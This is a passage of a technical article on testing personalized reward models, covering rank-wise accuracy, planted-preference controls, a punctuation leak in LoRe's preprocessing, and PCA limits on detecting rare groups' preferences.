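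Comparing reward vectors in raw embedding coordinates can also mislead, because two vectors can look different while giving nearly the same rewards. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, yet they predicted held-out choices about equally well (67.0% and 67.2%), and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. A tester can avoid this problem by first rescaling the features so that $C$, the matrix of differences between responses, becomes the identity matrix. The distance between two reward vectors then equals the typical difference between the reward gaps they produce.

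### Held-out accuracy at each rank

The next step is to fit the basis at rank 0 (the population average alone), then at rank 1, 2 and so on. The measure at each rank is how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose, counted separately for each group.

Suppose the ninety mildly dislike the second feature, at −0.2, instead of being indifferent to it. Half of the held-out pairs differ only in length and the other half only in the second feature, by one unit in each case.

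| Rank | Explained variance | Accuracy, ninety | Accuracy, ten | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 64.0% | 38.4% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

At rank 1, the basis explains 87% of the variance, and its average accuracy is only 2.3 points below the highest any model could reach with raters this inconsistent. But the model is wrong more often than right about the ten raters in the minority. They supply a tenth of the comparisons and an eighth of the variance, so wrong predictions about them can't lower average accuracy or explained variance by much.

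Accuracy can also hide the loss of a minority's preferences when it is measured on the minority alone, because it depends only on which response scores higher. In the original example, with the ninety at 0, the population's average on the second feature is slightly positive. The rank-1 model therefore picks the response the ten usually prefer and is as accurate for them as the rank-2 model, although it predicts that they prefer it 52% of the time when the true rate is 73%. On pairs that differ on the second feature, the logistic loss for the ten is higher at rank 1 (0.67 nats per comparison) than at rank 2 (0.58). A tester should report both accuracy and logistic loss.

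A simulation by Eldagla and colleagues shows that high average accuracy can hide how poorly a model captures differences between raters. The 60 simulated raters all had different tastes, spread over ten concepts. A model with a rank-1 basis predicted 89% of their held-out choices, even though it could rank the responses in only two ways, one the reverse of the other. It had only two rankings because a rank-1 basis makes every rater's reward function a multiple of the same one.

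Real benchmarks also give credit for predicting what most people want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict which response meets a particular user's stated needs. Models given no information about the user scored 70% to 75%, because many of those needs, such as a clear structure, are common to most people. A model given the user's actual criteria scored 98% to 99%.

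*P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM's raters into clusters of very unequal size, measures accuracy within each, and averages over the clusters so that small ones count as much as large ones. The result was 65.21%, against 65.32% when every comparison counted equally. The small gap suggests that accuracy is not much lower in small clusters overall. But a group whose preference the clustering ignores would be scattered among the clusters, so the average could miss low accuracy for that group. The average can also hide low accuracy in a single cluster. With 20 clusters, one at 45% would lower the average by only about a point if the rest were at 66%.

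Small groups also give imprecise results. If ten raters each make 15 held-out comparisons, the accuracy estimate rests on 150 choices and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is usually larger because choices by the same person tend to be similar. To account for this, the tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole raters.

### Planting a known preference

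A failed accuracy test can't distinguish a method that loses minority preferences from a group that has no distinct preference. Planting one settles this, because the tester knows what is there to find:

1. Choose a feature, a group share $p$ and an intensity $b$, and draw the group at random from the real raters.
2. For each comparison that a member made, take the reward gap under the population's average, add $b$ times the difference between the two responses on the feature, and redraw the choice with the Bradley–Terry probability. Leave everybody else's choices alone, so that the planted preference has to compete with real disagreements.
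3. Rerun the whole pipeline, including the filters and the rule that sets the rank, and then measure the group's retained share and held-out loss.
4. Repeat with new random groups and several values of $p$ and $b$, including $b = 0$. Record the smallest $b$ that the method reliably recovers at each group size.

Because the tester changes the choices but not the embeddings, the planted preference will rarely affect a choice if few response pairs differ on the feature, and the method will miss it just as it would miss a real one.

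### Results from Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues ran accuracy and planting tests on two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. From PRISM they used 1,029 raters, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 of its English-language raters, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

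The method fits each rater's reward as a population term plus a personal term, so setting every personal term to zero tests whether personalisation improves predictions. On Community Alignment, this changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. On both datasets, a rater's own fitted direction predicted that rater's choices no better than a direction fitted to another rater.

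The penalty on personal terms doesn't seem to explain why those terms didn't help. The researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the terms didn't help at any of them. They also didn't help for the 37 raters who had at least 250 comparisons each. For 60 new raters, personal weights gave an accuracy of 65.4% when learned from five comparisons and 66.1% when learned from 50, compared with 66.6% for the population term alone.

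To check that the method could find personal preferences, they planted some in two ways. The first used the 60 simulated raters, who all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. Their tastes conflicted so much that, on one split of the data, a single direction for everybody scored 52%, while each rater's own direction scored 91%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 percentage points. Even here, the method matched only about half of the raters to the right planted direction.

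The second control used PRISM's real embeddings. The researchers divided raters into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and added a signal for that preference to the embeddings. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. Making the signal eight times as strong did not raise accuracy further, and the fitted basis's alignment with the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10. This is probably because, when the signal is very strong, even a direction that only slightly resembles the planted one predicts most choices. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right direction.

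Neither control tested a small minority. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the two groups on PRISM, but its results suggest that they were nearly equal. Each rater's own direction scored 0.88, and a single direction for everybody scored 0.57. If the groups had been 90% and 10% of the raters, a single direction could have followed the larger group and scored about 0.80. An even split is the easiest case for a basis to capture. The simulated raters each made up less than 2% of their population, but they drew on the same ten concepts. Each rater liked some concepts and disliked others, so an average concept mattered to at least 12 of the 60, and every direction a rater depended on was shared with others. The controls also added a signal to the embeddings or built the responses around the planted concepts, so they didn't test whether ordinary responses differ enough to reveal a preference.

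Eldagla and colleagues say that the controls don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the embeddings encode differently, and that their result concerns what this method can recover from these data. They used two datasets and embeddings from a single reward model.

### The fault in LoRe's preprocessing

Eldagla and colleagues found a preprocessing fault in LoRe's released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. When the code converted both into input for the reward model, the rejected response gained brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could then identify the rejected response from its punctuation, without learning anything about what people prefer.

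The held-out data had the same fault, so held-out accuracy was about 0.98. Formatting both responses identically reduced it to about 0.59, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from. The fault had also made every function in the basis converge on the direction that detects the punctuation. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for PRISM, not 98%, so it is unclear how much the fault affected that result.

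Replacing all choices with coin tosses before any preprocessing and rerunning everything would have exposed LoRe's fault. Accuracy should fall to 50%, but it would have stayed near 98% because the code would have added the brackets to whichever response lost the toss. Tossing the coins after the embedding step would miss the fault, because the brackets would already be in place and accuracy would fall to 50%. Reporting accuracy by group would also have missed it, because the model would have scored about 98% for every group.

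Another useful control is to shuffle the personal weights among raters. If accuracy stays the same, the weights contain nothing specific to the person.

### Why the personal terms might not help

The result may mean that people mostly want the same things, and an experiment with real users gives this some support. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four language models without knowing which was which. One model had a learned adjustment for each participant, built from shared components much like a reward basis, and another was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Participants preferred these two models to the other two, an untuned model and one with a personalised prompt, but the individual adjustment did only marginally better than pooling. Kirk and colleagues note that pooled training can pick up some personal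 differences, because different people ask about different things.

Other evidence counts against general agreement. In a survey separate from their dataset, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, and choices varied widely within every country. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which collects ratings of how harmful AI responses are, fitting a model to individual annotators consistently worked better than fitting it to averaged ratings. That study found individual differences with a different method, giving a language model examples of each person's ratings instead of fitting a linear reward. However, harmfulness may divide people more than ordinary requests do.

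Too few comparisons per rater might also explain part of the result. On PRISM, 15 comparisons were enough to recover the planted preference, and Community Alignment has many times more, but the planted preference was strong and split the raters about evenly. A weak or rare preference could need far more data. Averaging over raters could also hide such a preference. As with the choice of rank, a 23-point gain for one rater in a hundred would raise the average by only 0.23 points, close to the noise of 0.19.

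PRISM's responses may also be too alike to reveal what divides people. Its models were told to stay under 50 words, so the data can hardly show a disagreement about length. The responses can hide even a preference that everyone holds. Zhang and colleagues had a language model relabel PRISM's comparisons to favour one value throughout, such as tradition, yet four standard training methods barely moved a model towards that value. When the researchers replaced the responses with sets written to represent diverse values, fine-tuned models beat the originals in 70% to 90% of comparisons.

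Community Alignment was built to avoid this problem, but the personal terms still didn't help there. The embeddings may be part of the reason. Eldagla and colleagues found that the directions for "safety" and "values" in their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.98. With directions this similar, a linear reward can hardly represent someone who cares about one and not the other, however many comparisons that person makes.

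For PRISM, similar responses seem the best-supported explanation. For Community Alignment, it is still unclear whether the explanation is coarse features or preferences that are weak or rare. Its 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each would help, because they show directly how often people disagree about the same responses, whereas each PRISM prompt has only one annotator. Until someone analyzes them, a developer using this setup has no basis for claiming either that personal weights improve predictions or that no minority needs them.

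### How rare a preference PCA can find

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a developer estimates a reward vector of $d$ features for each of $n$ raters, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, and runs PCA on the estimates. A real direction of disagreement stands out only if its variance exceeds about

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Below this limit, PCA can't distinguish the direction from thousands of others that vary only because of noise. *Sparse PCA* (2024) credits the result to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, and explains that below the limit, PCA's leading direction becomes perpendicular to the true one as $n$ and $d$ grow together. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013) uses the same limit to determine which differences between molecules can be detected from a set of microscope images.

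A group with share $p$ whose preferences differ from everyone else's by $b$ creates a variance of $p(1-p)b^2$. With 4,096 features, 1,000 raters and a group of 10%, the difference is detectable only if $0.09\,b^2 > 2.02\,\sigma^2$, so $b$ must exceed about 4.7σ. The next table gives the smallest detectable $b$ in other cases.

| Group share | 4,096 features, 1,000 raters | 4,096 features, 10,000 raters | 100 features, 1,000 raters |
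|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8σ | 1.6σ | 1.1σ |
| 10% | 4.7σ | 2.7σ | 1.9σ |
| 1% | 14.3σ | 8.0σ | 5.7σ |

If $b$ equals σ, PCA needs about half a million raters to find the preference of a group that makes up 10% of the pool. A higher rank doesn't help, because the extra directions are mostly noise. With 1,000 raters in the proportions of the hundred-rater example, PCA finds the dispute about length when σ is below 0.67, but it finds the second feature only when σ is below 0.21. Between those values, the basis misses the smaller group's preference at any practical rank, and no correction that starts from this basis can recover it.

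Crossing the limit isn't enough for a good estimate. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the squared overlap between the true direction and the estimated one. Writing $s$ for the direction's variance divided by $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma$ for $d/n$, it is

$$\frac{1 - \gamma/s^2}{1 + \gamma/s}$$

This equals the share of the group's preference that the estimated direction retains. For the group that makes up 10% of the 1,000 raters, the share is 7% at $b = 5\sigma$, 27% at $6\sigma$ and 65% at $10\sigma$.

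The limit is exact only for very large $n$ and $d$. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that in any real dataset, the chance of losing the direction rises without a sharp cut-off. The limit is also approximate for rewards, because estimates from choices don't have equal, independent noise in every feature. Methods that learn the basis and the weights together don't run PCA on separate estimates, so for them the figures are a guide to the scale of the problem.

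A better algorithm gains little if the direction could lie anywhere. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) shows that PCA's limit is the best possible in this setting when the noise is Gaussian. But if the developer knows which 100 of the 1,000 raters belong to the group and which feature to examine, comparing the group's average weight on that feature with everyone else's can reveal a difference of about 0.2σ, less than a twentieth of what PCA needs. It therefore makes sense to test an already named preference directly and reserve a direction for it.

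The limit also affects how many raters to recruit. If σ² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons per rater, doubling the comparisons per rater halves the limit, while doubling the number of raters divides it by only about 1.4. For a fixed budget, a direction would then be easier to detect with fewer raters who each make more comparisons. Barreto and colleagues' bound, however, implies that adding new raters is better, and a smaller pool is also more likely to miss a rare group entirely.

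### The case that shared bases help small groups

Defenders of shared bases can accept all this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Ten comparisons from a member of a small group aren't enough to determine 4,096 weights, but a shared basis also uses everyone else's data. Bose and colleagues make this argument for LoRe, and shared functions improved Mukherjee and colleagues' estimates for rare groups for the same reason.

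The argument is sound for tastes that a group shares with others. With 1,000 raters in the usual proportions and σ = 0.35, the limit is 0.25. The smaller group's feature has a variance of 0.09, so PCA misses it. If another fifth of the raters, from the larger group, also care about that feature and split evenly at +1 and −1, the variance rises to 0.29 and PCA finds the direction. The smaller group then benefits from the other raters' disagreement. But other raters' data can't help find a feature that only one group cares about.

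Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks which populations allow a shared basis to be learned efficiently. The answer is a condition called user diversity: the users' weights must together cover every direction of reward that could change which response is best for somebody. If they do, a simple learner that keeps refitting the model to users' choices makes only a limited total loss, however long it runs. If they don't, the loss of any learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. A sufficient condition is that the matrix

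$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[w_i w_i^\top\right]$$

has full rank, where $w_i$ is user $i$'s list of weights. For the hundred raters, $G$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the condition holds.

The condition would also hold if the smaller group were one person in a million, because 0.000001 is still greater than zero. It establishes that a rare preference can be learned eventually, but not that it can be learned from a realistic dataset. In Kang's main simulation, ten users had about 40,000 interactions each, while the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. The proof also assumes that the model has enough basis functions to represent every user exactly and that each user's best response beats the next best by a minimum margin. It therefore doesn't apply to a basis that has already dropped a direction to save space, or to people who were never in the pool.

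The result shows that a developer can't make up for missing diversity with a better algorithm. Together with the detection limit, it suggests first recruiting people who hold the preference, then showing them responses that differ on it, and only then debating how to weight them.

### What to report with a published basis

Anyone who publishes a reward basis should include enough for others to repeat these tests:

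1. The number of raters and comparisons in each group, before and after filtering, with a note on how and when the developer defined the groups.
2. The number of features, the rank and an estimate of σ, together with the smallest $b$ that a group of 10% and a group of 1% would need for detection.
3. Each group's retained share and average squared error, from comparisons that the basis never saw.
4. Held-out accuracy and logistic loss for each group at every rank from 0 upwards, with the number of comparisons behind each figure and intervals from resampling whole raters.
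5. The accuracy after replacing choices with coin tosses before preprocessing, and after shuffling personal weights among raters.
6. The results of planting preferences at several group sizes and intensities, including the ones that the method failed to recover.
7. The share of response pairs that differ noticeably on each feature that matters to a named group, so that readers can tell a missing preference from one that the raters had no chance to express.
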